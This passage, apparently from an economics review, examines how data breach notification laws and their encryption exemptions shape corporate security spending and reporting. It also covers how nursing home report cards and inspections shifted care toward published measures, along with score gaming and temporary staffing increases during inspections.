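Federal inspectors visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, write the citations themselves, and usually post them within a day, so a mine owner cannot keep violations out of the records by failing to look for them. A firm that suffers a breach usually has to discover it, decide whether the rules require disclosure, and report it. This difference may be the main reason mines responded more to disclosure than web server managers did, since the effects on share prices seem to be of similar size. Mines also receive citations routinely, while few firms suffer a breach in any given year.

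Bisogni and colleagues argue that a breach becomes publicly known only if the firm detects it, the firm notifies someone, and the news then reaches the public. They took 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 listed by the non-profit Identity Theft Resource Center and related the number in each state and industry to the provisions of the state's law. They assumed that firms in the same industry suffer breaches equally often in every state, so they attributed any remaining differences in the number listed to the law.

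States where the Attorney General published the notification letters had 43% more reported breaches than comparable states. Requiring firms to inform credit agencies was associated with 34% more. Many states let a firm stay silent if it concludes that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone, and this exemption was associated with 21% fewer. Bisogni and colleagues estimated that 1,264 breaches would have become public in 2015 if every state had published the letters and required notice to credit agencies, and none had allowed the exemption. Only 781 did, so about 38% did not become public. The estimate leaves out breaches that no one detected and breaches that firms hid illegally, so the true share is probably higher.

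The assumption of equal breach rates is debatable. California published its letters, and hackers may attack its many technology companies more often. The list also assigns each breach to the state where the company is headquartered, even if the victims live elsewhere. Bisogni and colleagues repeated the analysis without the finance and business sectors, where most multi-state companies are, and the effects were in the same direction.

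The size of the reported breaches supports their account. The median reported breach exposed roughly 3,000 to 6,000 records in states where only customers could alert the press, and far fewer in states where the Attorney General published the letters. A small breach is easier to keep quiet because fewer people know about it. If one recipient in 5,000 tells a journalist, 500 letters will lead to a news story about 10% of the time, and 6,000 letters about 70% of the time.

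Breaches have become more likely to be made public since then. Bisogni and colleagues counted 22 states that required firms to report breaches to the Attorney General, seven of which published the details. By January 2026, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 36 such states, 21 of which published the details. Estimates from the 2000s and 2010s may therefore understate the expected cost of a breach today.

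### Hiding, and not looking

A firm that finds a breach can report it and bear the costs, or hide it and risk paying more if it is discovered. If reporting costs R, and a hidden breach has probability q of being discovered and costing the firm H, hiding is cheaper on average when q × H is less than R.

In the two-asset example, R, the cost of reporting a breach promptly, is $80 million. A firm that reports every breach of A spends $5 million a year on prevention and expects to lose another $6 million from breaches, for a total of $11 million. Suppose a hidden breach has a 10% chance of being discovered, which would cost the firm an extra $170 million, more than twice R. Hiding then adds an average of $17 million to the cost of a breach. A firm that hides breaches of A spends $3.5 million a year on prevention and expects to lose $4.5 million, for a total of $8 million. Hiding saves it $3 million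 a year, but the probability of a breach of A is 5.6% instead of 4.2%, only slightly below the 6.25% without any duty to report. Reporting would become cheaper if late discovery cost more than $800 million or if the chance of discovery exceeded 47%, with the other figure unchanged.

Bisogni and colleagues found no sign that legal penalties determine whether firms disclose breaches. Reported breaches were about as common in states that capped the fines for failing to notify as in states that did not, and a right for customers to sue made no significant difference. They conclude that firms mostly fear the damage to their reputation if a cover-up came out. *Data Breach Disclosure Laws and Social Responsibility Initiatives* cites evidence that companies lost more market value when outsiders uncovered a breach that managers had kept secret than when the company disclosed one voluntarily. Managers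 probably hide the worst breaches, though, so some of the difference may reflect the damage done by the breach itself.

Hiding a known breach is illegal in most cases and requires several people to keep quiet, so not finding the breach is much easier. In California, the duty to disclose depends on what a business knows or reasonably believes, so a firm that never looks has little to report. Such a rule can discourage detection, whereas the fines for missed breaches in Laube and Böhme's model encourage too much detection.

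Suppose a monitoring system would catch a breach of A early and cut its direct cost from $64 million to $44 million. Without a duty to report, the system saves the firm $20 million per breach. With the duty, a breach that the firm catches and reports costs $44 million plus the $80 million penalty, or $124 million. Suppose also that a missed breach has a 25% chance of becoming public anyway. It then costs $64 million plus an expected penalty of $20 million, or $84 million, so the firm is better off without the system even if the system is free. Monitoring usually covers the whole network, so going without it also makes trade secrets easier to steal. A duty to report one risk can therefore crowd out protection against another even when the firm has no budget limit.

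The evidence that firms behave this way is indirect. Bisogni and colleagues found that retailers and other ordinary businesses reported far fewer breaches per firm than other sectors, about a quarter of the rate in finance and a ninth of the rate in medicine. The breaches they did report included more hacking than expected and many fewer accidental disclosures, 29 compared with the 51 expected from their share of all breaches. Because firms in every sector make such mistakes, Bisogni and colleagues suspect that retailers often fail to notice or report them. The data don't show whether this is deliberate. Banks and hospitals also have federal reporting rules, which retailers mostly lack, and small retailers may not have anyone responsible for detecting breaches.

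Even firms that report breaches are slow to detect them. In a set of 430 notification letters from 2014, firms sent the letter an average of 102 days after the breach and 44 days after discovering it. Hacks took 71% longer to discover than accidental disclosures, and insider theft took about five times as long.

Firms also limit what they learn after a breach. *Attorney-client privilege* usually keeps communications between a lawyer and a client confidential, and *work product immunity* protects documents that a lawyer's side prepares for a lawsuit. If a lawyer hires the investigators, the firm can argue that their findings should stay out of court. According to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022), in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response*, a firm that suspects a breach now often calls a lawyer before it calls a security company, and the lawyer runs the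 whole response. When they wrote, it was still unclear how far this changed the investigations.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) are much more critical in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* than in their earlier study, arguing that the fight for confidentiality harms security. They interviewed security teams, breach lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and insurance brokers, as Baker (2022) describes in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*. Lawyers limit and shape what a breached firm's staff and outside consultants write down, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). Leaving a report unwritten keeps it from plaintiffs, but also from the engineers who have to fix the network.

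The threat of lawsuits is the cause here, and breach laws add to it because the required notices alert potential plaintiffs that they have a case. A duty to notify may therefore lead a firm to learn less from each breach. The weakness that exposed customer data may also expose the firm's designs or source code, and in that case an incomplete investigation leaves both at risk. Interviews are good evidence that the practice exists, but they cannot show how many breaches follow from it, and the people who complain most, such as investigators and insurers, have their own reasons to want the reports.

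### What under-reporting does to the evidence

The number of reported breaches equals actual breaches multiplied by the share that firms report. A disclosure law is meant to reduce actual breaches and raise the reported share, which push the reported number in opposite directions. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and firms report half of them. If a law cuts breaches to 90 and raises the reported share to 60%, reported breaches rise from 50 to 54, and the law appears to have failed even though actual breaches fell.

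Estimates by Bisogni and colleagues suggest that the distortion could be large. If publishing the letters raises the number of reported breaches by 43%, a law that introduced publication and cut actual breaches by 30% would leave the reported count almost unchanged. One working paper that Vaaler and Greenwood cite found that breach laws significantly increased notifications between 2005 and 2012, which is what better reporting would produce.

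Fourteen states began publishing their breach notices during the study period, in some cases when the law itself took effect. Vaaler and Greenwood therefore repeated the analysis without breaches that came from Attorneys General, and again with only health care breaches, most of which come from federal records. Neither version showed an effect. These checks remove much but not all of the distortion, because most firms had no duty to write to their customers before their state had a law. Journalists therefore had fewer letters to hear about, regardless of what the Attorney General published.

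The breach lists also have gaps. For 2014, Bisogni and colleagues found 783 breaches on the Identity Theft Resource Center's list but only 330 on the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's. Vaaler and Greenwood used a later version of the Clearinghouse list, which may be more complete. A list that misses half the breaches can still show a trend correctly, but only if it misses the same share every year and in every state.

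Identity theft figures depend on victims reporting the crime, not on firms' honesty. Someone who has just received a breach letter is more likely to check their accounts, notice a fraud and report it. This would hide part of any real fall in identity theft, so the 6.1% estimate may be too low.

Murciano-Goroff's measure avoids the problem because a web server usually reveals its software version to any visitor, whether or not the firm has ever reported a breach. Mine inspectors' citations avoid it too. Mines report their own injuries, so Christensen and colleagues counted only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, which a mine can rarely conceal. The problem is harder for researchers who study nursing homes, because the homes assess their own residents and can make the published figures overstate the quality of care.

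## Encryption exemptions in breach notification laws

Breach notification laws exempt some losses of customer data, so firms can legally avoid the cost of reporting them. In most American states, the simplest way to qualify is to encrypt the data beforehand, so that a thief who steals a laptop without the key generally can't read the data.

The exemption for encrypted data makes sense because telling people about a theft that cannot hurt them would only cause alarm. But it also makes encryption far more valuable to firms than other security measures that may protect just as much.

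### How the exemption steers spending

Suppose a firm can spend $200,000 a year either on encrypting its laptops or on a monitoring system that halves the chance of a network break-in. Each year there is a 20% chance that an employee loses a laptop full of customer records, which would cost the firm $100,000. There is also a 10% chance that hackers break into the network and copy both the customer records and the firm's product designs, which would cost it $5 million.

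If the firm has no duty to report breaches, monitoring saves it an average of $250,000 a year and is worth buying. Encryption saves the firm nothing, because it still loses the laptop and customers bear the harm if someone misuses their records.

Suppose a law now adds $4 million to the cost of any breach the firm must report. Monitoring saves $450,000 a year, since a break-in now costs $9 million. Encryption saves $800,000, because the loss of an encrypted laptop doesn't require notice. The firm drops the monitoring and encrypts the laptops. Customers benefit because the chance that someone obtains their readable records falls from 24% to 10%, but the product designs are less safe because the chance of a break-in rises back from 5% to 10%.

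This crowding out depends on both the exemption and the tight budget. Without the exemption, the firm would have to send letters about encrypted laptops too. If customers reacted to those letters as badly as to any others, encryption would save the firm nothing, and it would keep the monitoring. With the exemption but $400,000 to spend, the firm would buy both encryption and monitoring.

The scope of the exemption depends on the law's wording. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, classified the laws of 40 states and the District of Columbia in force at the end of 2008. Twenty-six exempted any loss of encrypted data from notification, even if the thief also had the key. Ten withdrew the exemption in that case, and five did not explicitly exempt encrypted data. The security software industry had lobbied hard for broad exemptions.

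Encrypted data can be stolen along with its key. In August 2006 a thief took a laptop with the details of 28,400 patients from the car of a nurse at a Detroit-area hospital, and the nurse had kept the username and password with it. Under the 26 laws with the broadest exemptions, a hospital in that position would not have had to tell its patients. Weak encryption could also qualify. Thaw notes in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014) that a file locked with the method built into Microsoft Office 2003 would probably have met the legal definitions, although an attacker could break it easily.

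The federal rule for health data, which dates from 2009, is stricter. It applies only to "unsecured" patient information, as the law firm Holland & Hart's *Encrypt Your Devices or Face HIPAA Penalties* explains, so encrypted data is exempt only if the encryption meets official standards. According to the National Law Review, the exemption does not cover organisations that keep the key on the same device as the data. An Illinois hospice still had to notify patients, local media and the federal health department after an encrypted laptop was stolen. *Encryption -- Not Always the "Silver Bullet"* (2010), by the law firm Mintz, uses the case to argue for better staff training.

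### What security chiefs told researchers

Thaw, a legal scholar, interviewed nine chief information security officers in 2008 and 2009 for about two hours each. They worked at large organisations in fields including health care, finance, telecommunications and computer hardware. Five of them brought up notification laws, unprompted, as a major influence on their work.

One healthcare security chief said the laws had led the organisation to encrypt 40,000 laptops very quickly. A telecommunications company had started to require encryption on every computer. In the most critical account, also from health care, a security team had set out after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to build its own tools and skills to defend against large network attacks. After the notification laws spread, security investment moved "essentially to crypto", with little thought about whether anyone ever used the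 data being encrypted.

That is a firsthand account of crowding out, but it comes from only one person. Thaw describes the speaker in the same words as the one with the 40,000 laptops, so they may be the same person. The interviews include no budget figures. A security chief at a financial firm was much happier with the exemption because it set a clear goal and let the firm choose the technology.

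Thaw's explanation resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work. Senior managers who know little about security can easily check whether every laptop is encrypted, but they cannot judge a plan for catching intruders. Once the law gives them something simple to check, they rely less on the security chief's judgment about which threats matter most. Thaw compares the result to a bank that locks its vault but leaves a back window open.

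An earlier study found a more helpful effect. In 2007 a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, published a literature review and interviews with seven security chiefs, according to *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007), an announcement by TRUST, a research centre that helped to fund the study. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the study's summary in *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (2007), a post on his blog, Schneier on Security. The security chiefs said that the duty to notify had "empowered" them to add access controls and auditing as well as encryption. Some circulated news reports of other firms' breaches to their staff, and some organisations fixed similar weaknesses in their own systems after a breach elsewhere.

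These are signs of spillover. Access controls limit who can open a file, and auditing records who did. Both can protect source code as well as customer records, but the summary describes stronger standards for personal information and includes no information on whether firms applied them more widely. Fixing a weakness in a shared system protects everything on it, which fits Murciano-Goroff's finding that web server software became slightly newer after California's law.

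Both accounts could be true of the same firm. A notification law may help a security chief get money for anything that makes a notice less likely, and make it harder to get money for everything else. Sixteen interviews cannot show which effect is larger. The two accounts are also not fully independent, since Thaw took part in the Berkeley research and wrote its outline, *Chief Security Officer Study Summary*, with Burstein and Mulligan. Security chiefs also have an interest in the answer, because they benefit from laws that bring them money and tend to dislike rules that limit their discretion.

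Many firms hardly responded to the exemption. *Are "Better" Security Breach Notification Laws Possible?* (Winn, 2009) cites a 2008 survey of 60 American organisations in which 47% had not finished encrypting their laptops and 29% their backup tapes. Only 7% encrypted sensitive data at every stage. Winn concludes that the laws impose high costs on the few firms that suffer breaches and give most others only a weak reason to change. If the law led a firm to spend only a little more on encryption, that spending cannot have displaced much other security spending.

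### Encryption and data loss in hospitals

Miller and Tucker tested whether the encryption exemption changed what organisations bought, using a yearly survey of which IT systems American hospitals use. They studied 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. Some state laws excused hospitals from the duty to notify. The encryption exemption should not influence those hospitals, so they provide a check on the results.

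| Does the law cover hospitals? | Exemption for encrypted data | Hospitals using encryption before the law | After the law | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Blanket | 38% | 52% | +13 |
| Yes | Limited or none | 50% | 54% | +4 |
| No | Blanket | 47% | 54% | +8 |
| No | Limited or none | 50% | 58% | +7 |

(The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.) Encryption rose much more under a blanket exemption where the law covered hospitals, but the type of exemption made almost no difference where it did not. Hospitals in the first row started well behind the others, so some of their rise may have been catching up, but the link remained when Miller and Tucker controlled for lasting differences between states and the general trend over time. These results are better evidence than the interviews are that the exemption itself led organisations to buy encryption.

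Data losses did not fall as a result. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a breach recorded on a public list kept by volunteers. Hospitals with encryption were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to be on the list than similar hospitals without it. Miller and Tucker estimated that encryption raised the likelihood of being listed by 1.5 points among hospitals that adopted it because of an exemption, assuming that exemptions affect breaches only by encouraging encryption.

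Most of the increase came from lost equipment and fraud by insiders, with no clear increase in theft. Miller and Tucker speculate that staff may take less care of a laptop they believe is encrypted, and that managers may control access to records less strictly. Encryption also doesn't stop misuse by employees who are allowed to read the data. At the mortgage company Countrywide, which advertised its encryption, an employee downloaded the records of up to two million customers and prospects between 2006 and 2008 to sell them.

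The size of the effect is hard to believe. About half the hospitals used encryption, so a difference of 1.5 percentage points implies a yearly risk of roughly 2.7% with encryption and 1.2% without it. Carelessness alone seems unlikely to double the risk. States that adopted blanket exemptions may have changed in other ways at the same time, and the fraud result rests on only about 64 cases. Better publicity under the new laws could also have inflated the numbers, but when Miller and Tucker removed 39 cases that came to light through official state lists, the difference was still 1.2 points. The survey asked only whether a hospital used encryption, so one that encrypted a few computers counted the same as one that encrypted everything.

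Miller and Tucker also counted publicised losses, not harm to patients, and encryption probably does reduce the harm from a lost laptop. They had no data on staff training or access controls, so they could not tell whether hospitals neglected other protections, which is the more relevant question here. Fraud by a clerk who reads patient records is generally reportable too, because the clerk sees the data in readable form. If hospitals did neglect other protections, the exemption weakened protection of the same data that the notification laws cover. Any effect on unreportable harms would be additional.

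### Compliance budgets and company secrets

Trade secrets, such as product designs, source code and unannounced plans, are valuable because competitors do not know them. Firms rarely announce the theft of a secret, since notification laws seldom require them to. Trade secret law still gives firms some reason to guard their secrets, because courts generally protect a secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

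Forrester Consulting's *The Value Of Corporate Secrets* (2010) is the survey that most directly addresses the balance between the two kinds of data. In November 2009 Forrester surveyed 305 people in charge of IT security decisions at companies and public bodies in North America, Europe and Australia. It distinguished secrets from "custodial" data, such as customer, medical and payment card records, which laws or contracts oblige an organisation to protect. On average, respondents attributed 62% of the value of their most important information to secrets and 38% to custodial data, but their organisations devoted 39% of their security budgets to compliance and 41% to protecting other sensitive information. Nearly 90% of respondents agreed that compliance was the main driver of their data security programmes.

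Forrester concluded from a survey that firms underinvest in protecting their secrets (Microsoft press release, *New Independent Study Reveals Enterprises Are Under-Investing*, 2010). Microsoft and RSA, which commissioned the survey, both sold security products.

Even if the figures are right, the conclusion does not follow, because a firm should not necessarily divide its spending in proportion to value. In the two-asset example, a firm with plenty of money spends roughly in proportion to the square root of each possible loss. If secrets and custodial data were equally vulnerable, secrets worth 62% of the total should receive about 56% of the spending on the two. The surveyed firms spent 51% on secrets, which is about five percentage points too little, rather than the eleven implied by a split by value.

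The valuations are rough. Respondents chose their five most valuable types of information from a list of 17 and could value each at no more than $1 million, so the survey probably understates the value of a secret on which a whole business depends. Correcting for this would widen the gap. But spending on compliance may also protect secrets, and the survey counted following a firm's own security policies as compliance. Nearly 70% of respondents said complying with internal policies had led them to spend more time, money or effort on protecting data, compared with 62% for laws and regulations.

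Forrester's figures on past incidents are stronger evidence. Over two years, the average organisation lost seven laptops containing sensitive information, at about $26,000 each, and had about one case of an employee stealing sensitive documents, which cost about $363,000. These figures cover direct costs, such as legal fees and investigations, but not any lost advantage over competitors. Forrester notes that firms used full-disk encryption and similar tools mostly to limit accidental losses of custodial data, and less often to prevent theft. One would expect this pattern from the exemption, but the survey was done only once, so it cannot show whether firms spent more on protecting secrets before the notification laws.

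Secrets made up 70% or more of the value in fields such as professional and technical services, but only 34% in health care. The security chief who complained most to Thaw about encryption worked in health care, where focusing on personal data is easiest to justify.

### Disclosure combined with broader duties

Thaw also used breach counts to argue that notification laws work much better alongside broader security duties. Hospitals and financial firms already had such duties under two federal laws, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. These laws require an organisation to assess its risks and to write and follow a security plan, but let it make most of the technical choices.

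Thaw studied 2,107 breaches from 2000 to 2010, taken from the same volunteer-run list that Miller and Tucker used. Of these, 810 were in health care and finance, and 1,297 were at organisations that had no such duties before. Reported breaches rose until about the summer of 2008, when Thaw assumes all organisations knew they had to report. After that, the number reported per month fell by about 0.15 each month in health care and finance and by 0.59 elsewhere, nearly four times as fast.

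Thaw argues that the slower fall among hospitals and financial firms, which had broader duties, shows that they were better protected to begin with, not that they did worse. The argument assumes that all organisations have the same reasons to improve and can only become so secure, so those that improve slowly must have had less left to fix. On this reading, notification combined with broader duties may be up to four times as effective as notification alone.

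The inference is weak because breaches would also have fallen slowly if the broader duties had made organisations complacent or had no effect. A faster fall in health care and finance would have looked like a success for the duties too. To tell these explanations apart, Thaw would have needed the number of breaches per organisation before the fall began, but the list does not say how many organisations each group contained.

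The fourfold difference in slopes is also uncertain. The slope for health care and finance is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from −0.34 to +0.04, so these breaches may not have fallen at all. Part of the difference also reflects how many breaches each group had. If Thaw numbered the months from January 2000, the fitted lines imply that breaches in health care and finance fell from about 14 to 10 a month between late 2008 and the end of 2010, while the others fell from about 25 to 10. In percentage terms, the second decline is about twice as large as the first.

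Miller and Tucker also note that from late 2009 a federal rule required health organisations to report breaches affecting more than 500 patients. More than half of the 810 breaches were in health care, so the new rule may have kept the reported number up even if actual breaches were falling.

Thaw acknowledges that the ratio depends on the turning points chosen, but says that breaches fell more slowly in health care and finance whichever dates he tried, and that even a twofold difference would matter. Neither point explains what a slower fall means, which is the main problem.

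The interviews offer some support for broader duties. All the security chiefs in health care and finance valued their part in shaping the federal rules, and said the flexibility let them concentrate on the most important risks. But the chief who saw investment shift to encryption also worked in health care, so the broader duties did not prevent a skew there. The duties protect patient and customer records, so even if they made notification four times as effective, that would not show that trade secrets were any safer.

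### What is known about trade secrets

None of these studies measured what firms spent on protecting trade secrets before and after a notification law. The closest is *Data Innovation Complementarity and Firm Growth* (Fedyk, Gomes and colleagues, 2024), which uses difference-in-differences to track patenting by listed American firms as their home states adopted notification laws. It weights patents by how often later patents cite them, and separates firms whose data security inventors also work on other inventions from firms whose data security inventors rarely do.

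The firms with shared inventors gained roughly 10 to 20 weighted patents a year after the laws, compared with an average of 17 across all firms. Up to five of these were in data security. Patents at the other firms fell by one or two a year, although the fall was not significant in one version of the analysis. An earlier version of the paper, Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes's *Data Risk, Firm Growth and Innovation* (2024), grouped firms by how closely their business resembled that of companies with AI patents. It also found more innovation at AI-intensive firms and less at the rest.

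Fedyk and colleagues explain the gains as a spillover of expertise. When a firm needs better data security, its security inventors learn things that they can use in other products. Their example is Amazon's 1-Click ordering, which grew out of patented technology for sending financial information securely. Amazon introduced 1-Click in the 1990s, so notification laws did not prompt it. The fall at other firms may have happened because compliance costs took money from research. If so, the laws crowded out invention rather than the protection of existing secrets.

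Patents are also a poor measure of how well a firm guards its secrets. A patent publishes the invention, so a firm that fears theft may patent something it would otherwise have kept secret. More patents could therefore mean either that a firm's secrets had become safer or that the firm had given up on keeping them.

Miller and Tucker's hospital data could support a more direct test. The survey also records whether each hospital has a firewall, which helps protect everything on the network by screening traffic in and out. They used this information only to control for differences between hospitals. If hospitals covered by a blanket exemption had become slower than others to install firewalls, that would be evidence that encryption was crowding out broader protection. The same test for trade secrets would need similar records for manufacturers or software companies, which have far more secrets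 to lose.

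## Nursing home report cards and the quality that goes unreported

Researchers can compare reported and unreported quality in American nursing homes, a comparison that is missing for trade secrets, because government inspectors also check aspects of care that the published scores leave out.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services launched its report cards, the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, in six pilot states in April 2002 and nationwide that November. The initiative published ten measures, four on patients recovering from a hospital stay and six on long-term residents (Konetzka 2012). It left out homes with fewer than about 20 to 30 assessments.

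Inspectors visit each home about once a year. They check roughly 190 items in three groups, as Lu describes in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* The quality of care group includes pressure sores and medication errors, the quality of life group includes dignity and clean linen, and the administration group includes privacy and protection from abuse. A home gets a citation for each item that falls below the minimum standard. Most report card measures overlap with the quality of care group.

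The citations were already public, but families found it hard to compare one home with another. Lu therefore calls an item "unreported" if it is public but families have to search harder for it. The mine safety records were also public but harder to find before Congress made companies put them in their financial reports. In the pilot states, 88% of homes had heard of the initiative, and visits to the government's nursing home pages rose tenfold.

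### Effort moved between tasks

*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu 2012) found that homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. It found no evidence that they had cut the inputs that affect quality. Lu concludes that homes moved effort from one task to another without necessarily improving care overall, as the multitask model predicts.

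The nonprofit paper covers 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002, some before the launch and others after it. Lu compared these two groups in the six pilot states, and also in 30 other states and the District of Columbia, which did not have report cards yet. The table gives the estimated effect on for-profit homes, which were 78% of the sample. The 95% ranges come from the published standard errors.

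| Measure (lower is better) | Average | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Published on the report cards* | | | |
| Residents needing help with daily activities | 26.8% | −0.1 points | −2.5 to +2.2 |
| Residents mostly in bed or in a chair | 4.6% | −1.0 points | −2.0 to +0.05 |
| Residents needing help to move about | 27.1% | −0.9 points | −3.6 to +1.8 |
| Residents with poor bowel or bladder control | 4.6% | −1.0 points | −1.9 to −0.2 |
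| Residents depressed or anxious | 32.3% | −2.3 points | −6.4 to +1.8 |
| *Citations per inspection* | | | |
| Unpublished items, quality of care | 1.1 | −0.01 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| Unpublished items, quality of life and administration | 4.5 | +1.0 | +0.6 to +1.4 |
| All items | 6.7 | +1.2 | +0.7 to +1.8 |

Lu reports statistically significant improvements in two of the five published measures, one of them only at the 10% level. The paper lists the same average for both measures, apparently by mistake, so it is hard to tell how large the gains were relative to the average. Citations for quality of life and administration rose by about one per inspection, or 23% of the average.

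Unpublished items within quality of care did not change. Lu suggests that these items compete with the published ones for nurses' time but also benefit from the same work, and that the two effects cancelled out. For example, a nurse who helps a resident out of bed may notice that the resident is dehydrated, but is no more likely to change the linen. On this reading, crowding out occurred in the same homes where the work has little in common with the published measures, but spillover offset it where the work is similar.

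The evidence that citations rose is weaker than it looks. In the raw averages, for-profit homes in the pilot states went from 6.84 citations per inspection to 6.98, while those elsewhere went from 7.23 to 6.96. That is a relative rise of 0.41, a third of the estimate in the table, and most of it comes from the fall in the other states. The rest of the estimate comes from Lu's statistical controls, and a version with different controls gives 1.55. Standard errors also tend to be too small when only a few states have a policy, and here only six did.

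Stricter inspectors could also explain part of the result. Citations for published items, calculated by subtracting those for unpublished items from the total, seem to have risen too, by about 0.2 per inspection. If care had improved on the published items, one would expect fewer citations for them.

Even if homes did move effort to the published measures, residents may have gained from it. Lu points out that those measures could be the ones that matter most for residents' health, which would make the shift a sensible use of limited staff. Citations for privacy and linen don't measure whether residents' health improved overall.

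### Nonprofit homes

Lu found that nonprofit homes reacted to the report cards much as for-profit homes did, although they had about one citation fewer per inspection to begin with. Nonprofits might have less reason to cut corners where families are unlikely to look, because they have no owners who would profit from it.

The evidence that nonprofit and for-profit homes reacted alike is weak. Citations rose by 0.4 less at nonprofit homes, but the 95% range for the difference runs from 1.8 less to 1.0 more, so nonprofit homes could have reacted much less than for-profit homes or much more.

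Lu also found no significant change in the cost of care or labour costs in nonprofit homes' accounts, although the margins of error are about 7% and 8% respectively. Homes that improve their published scores without spending more have to take the effort from other work, so this result fits the fixed-budget version of the two-asset example.

Unpublished care worsened more in homes that relied more on donations. Each extra percentage point of revenue from donations was associated with about 0.4 more citations per inspection after the launch. Lu suspects that some homes raised their published scores to impress small donors, who cannot easily judge the care themselves. Only 542 of the 1,035 nonprofit homes reported donations, but the association remained positive whether Lu excluded the others or assumed they received none.

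### Other studies of unpublished care

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) reached a more mixed conclusion in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care*. They found that aspects of care that were not reported improved in homes with high published scores but got worse, or at best no better, in low-scoring homes.

This split is roughly what one would expect if the outcome depends on budgets. A well-staffed home can work on its published measures without taking nurses away from other care, and better training or management may improve everything at once. A home that is short of nurses has to choose between the published measures and other care. But the good homes may already have been improving, and the bad ones declining, for reasons unrelated to the report cards.

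A companion study, *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*, examined patients recovering from a hospital stay between 1999 and 2005, using homes too small for the report cards as a comparison group. Two of the three published measures improved. The study also tracked an unpublished outcome, the rate at which patients returned to hospital within 30 days for a problem that better care might have prevented. That rate did not improve significantly, and in some cases it got worse.

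Several differences in design could account for the disagreement between these studies:

- **What counts as unpublished care.** Lu's citations cover matters such as dignity and record-keeping, while a return to hospital reflects medical care as a whole.
- **Which patients.** A patient who stays for three weeks after a hip operation needs different things from a resident who stays for years.
- **Which homes served for comparison.** Lu compared states with and without report cards. The post-acute study compared large homes with small ones, which may have been on a different path anyway.
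- **How long.** Lu's data end less than six months after the launch, when homes had little time to hire. The post-acute study has about three years of data after it.

An average can also hide the pattern that Werner, Konetzka and Kruse found. If half the homes improve their unpublished care and half neglect it, the average change may be close to zero.

The report cards may not have given homes much reason to change. Stevenson (2006) found that publishing the scores had little effect on how many beds homes filled. Grabowski and Town (2011), in *Does Information Matter?*, found that the initiative was generally unrelated to quality or demand, though homes facing more competition improved more than others. Konetzka's review describes the gains in quality as small and inconsistent. But Lu found that demand became sensitive to the published measures.

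If few families chose a home by its scores, homes gained little from better scores and had little reason to neglect anything else to get them. An extra citation per inspection, as Lu found, is a surprisingly large effect for such a weak incentive. The incentive grew in 2008, when the government condensed its data into a rating of one to five stars. *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* (2023), given to a Senate committee, cites research showing that one-star homes then lost market share and five-star homes gained it.

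### Improvement on paper

A nursing home can improve its score without improving its care, because the measures for recovering patients count only those who stay for a minimum time. A patient who goes back to hospital early is not counted. *Shipping out instead of shaping up* (2013) identifies extra hospital stays as an unintended effect of public reporting and attributes them to this exclusion.

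Suppose a nursing home has 50 recovering patients, 10 of them in severe pain, so its published score is 20%. If it sends two of the ten back to hospital before they count toward the score, the score improves to 16.7%, although no one is in less pain. Returns to hospital, which are not published, rise because the home is manipulating its score and not because it has too few nurses, so a larger budget would not fix the problem.

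Many homes also leave serious falls and pressure sores out of their assessments of residents, so their published figures overstate the quality of their care.

In *Under pressure*, Ody-Brasier and Sharkey (2019) studied what happened when the government changed the number of nursing hours a home needed for each star. Homes at risk of losing a star tended to report more nursing hours afterwards. More nursing would be expected to reduce bedsores, but residents of these homes did not have fewer. Ody-Brasier and Sharkey could not prove that homes had made up the hours, but they found little support for two other explanations, that the homes had hired too few nurses or had used them badly.

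The case for crowding out is weaker if nursing homes reported false figures. In the post-acute study, the published scores depended on the homes' own assessments, while the data on returns to hospital came from insurance claims, which a home cannot easily alter. If some of the published gains were false, the homes may have changed little about their care, and the lack of improvement in unreported areas would not show that they had moved staff away from those areas.

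Hospital report cards have a longer history, but they are less useful for studying unreported quality because their best-known results concern the published outcome. The review *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports that New York's risk-adjusted death rate after heart bypass surgery fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, after the state introduced public reporting. This comparison does not separate the effect of reporting from any decline that would have happened anyway, and it does not cover patients with other conditions.

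*Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes* found that 95.2% of stroke patients at hospitals that report publicly received care that met every standard, compared with 92.3% at other hospitals. This difference may exist because better hospitals are more willing to report. The figures also don't show whether hospitals neglected anything else. Ody-Brasier and Sharkey cite earlier research in which medical facilities lowered their death rates by admitting healthier patients.

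### Better care while the inspectors are there

Payroll records, available from 2017, show how nursing homes were staffed each day. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) uses them to track staffing in more than 15,000 homes before, during and after the annual inspection.

Staffing peaked on the day before the inspection ended, when total staff hours were 5.9% above normal and nurses' hours were 8% above. Almost all the extra nursing hours came from the homes' own employees, not temporary workers. On the day after the inspection, staff hours fell to slightly below normal. Admissions also fell around the time of the inspection, by up to 9%. Homes temporarily sent away more patients, mostly to hospitals, and this increase reached its maximum of 4% before staffing peaked. Both steps leave more staff for each remaining patient.

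The effect was larger in homes with low previous ratings, in competitive areas, and where nurses were easier to find. Homes therefore seem to have responded both to what they stood to gain and to whether they could find staff.

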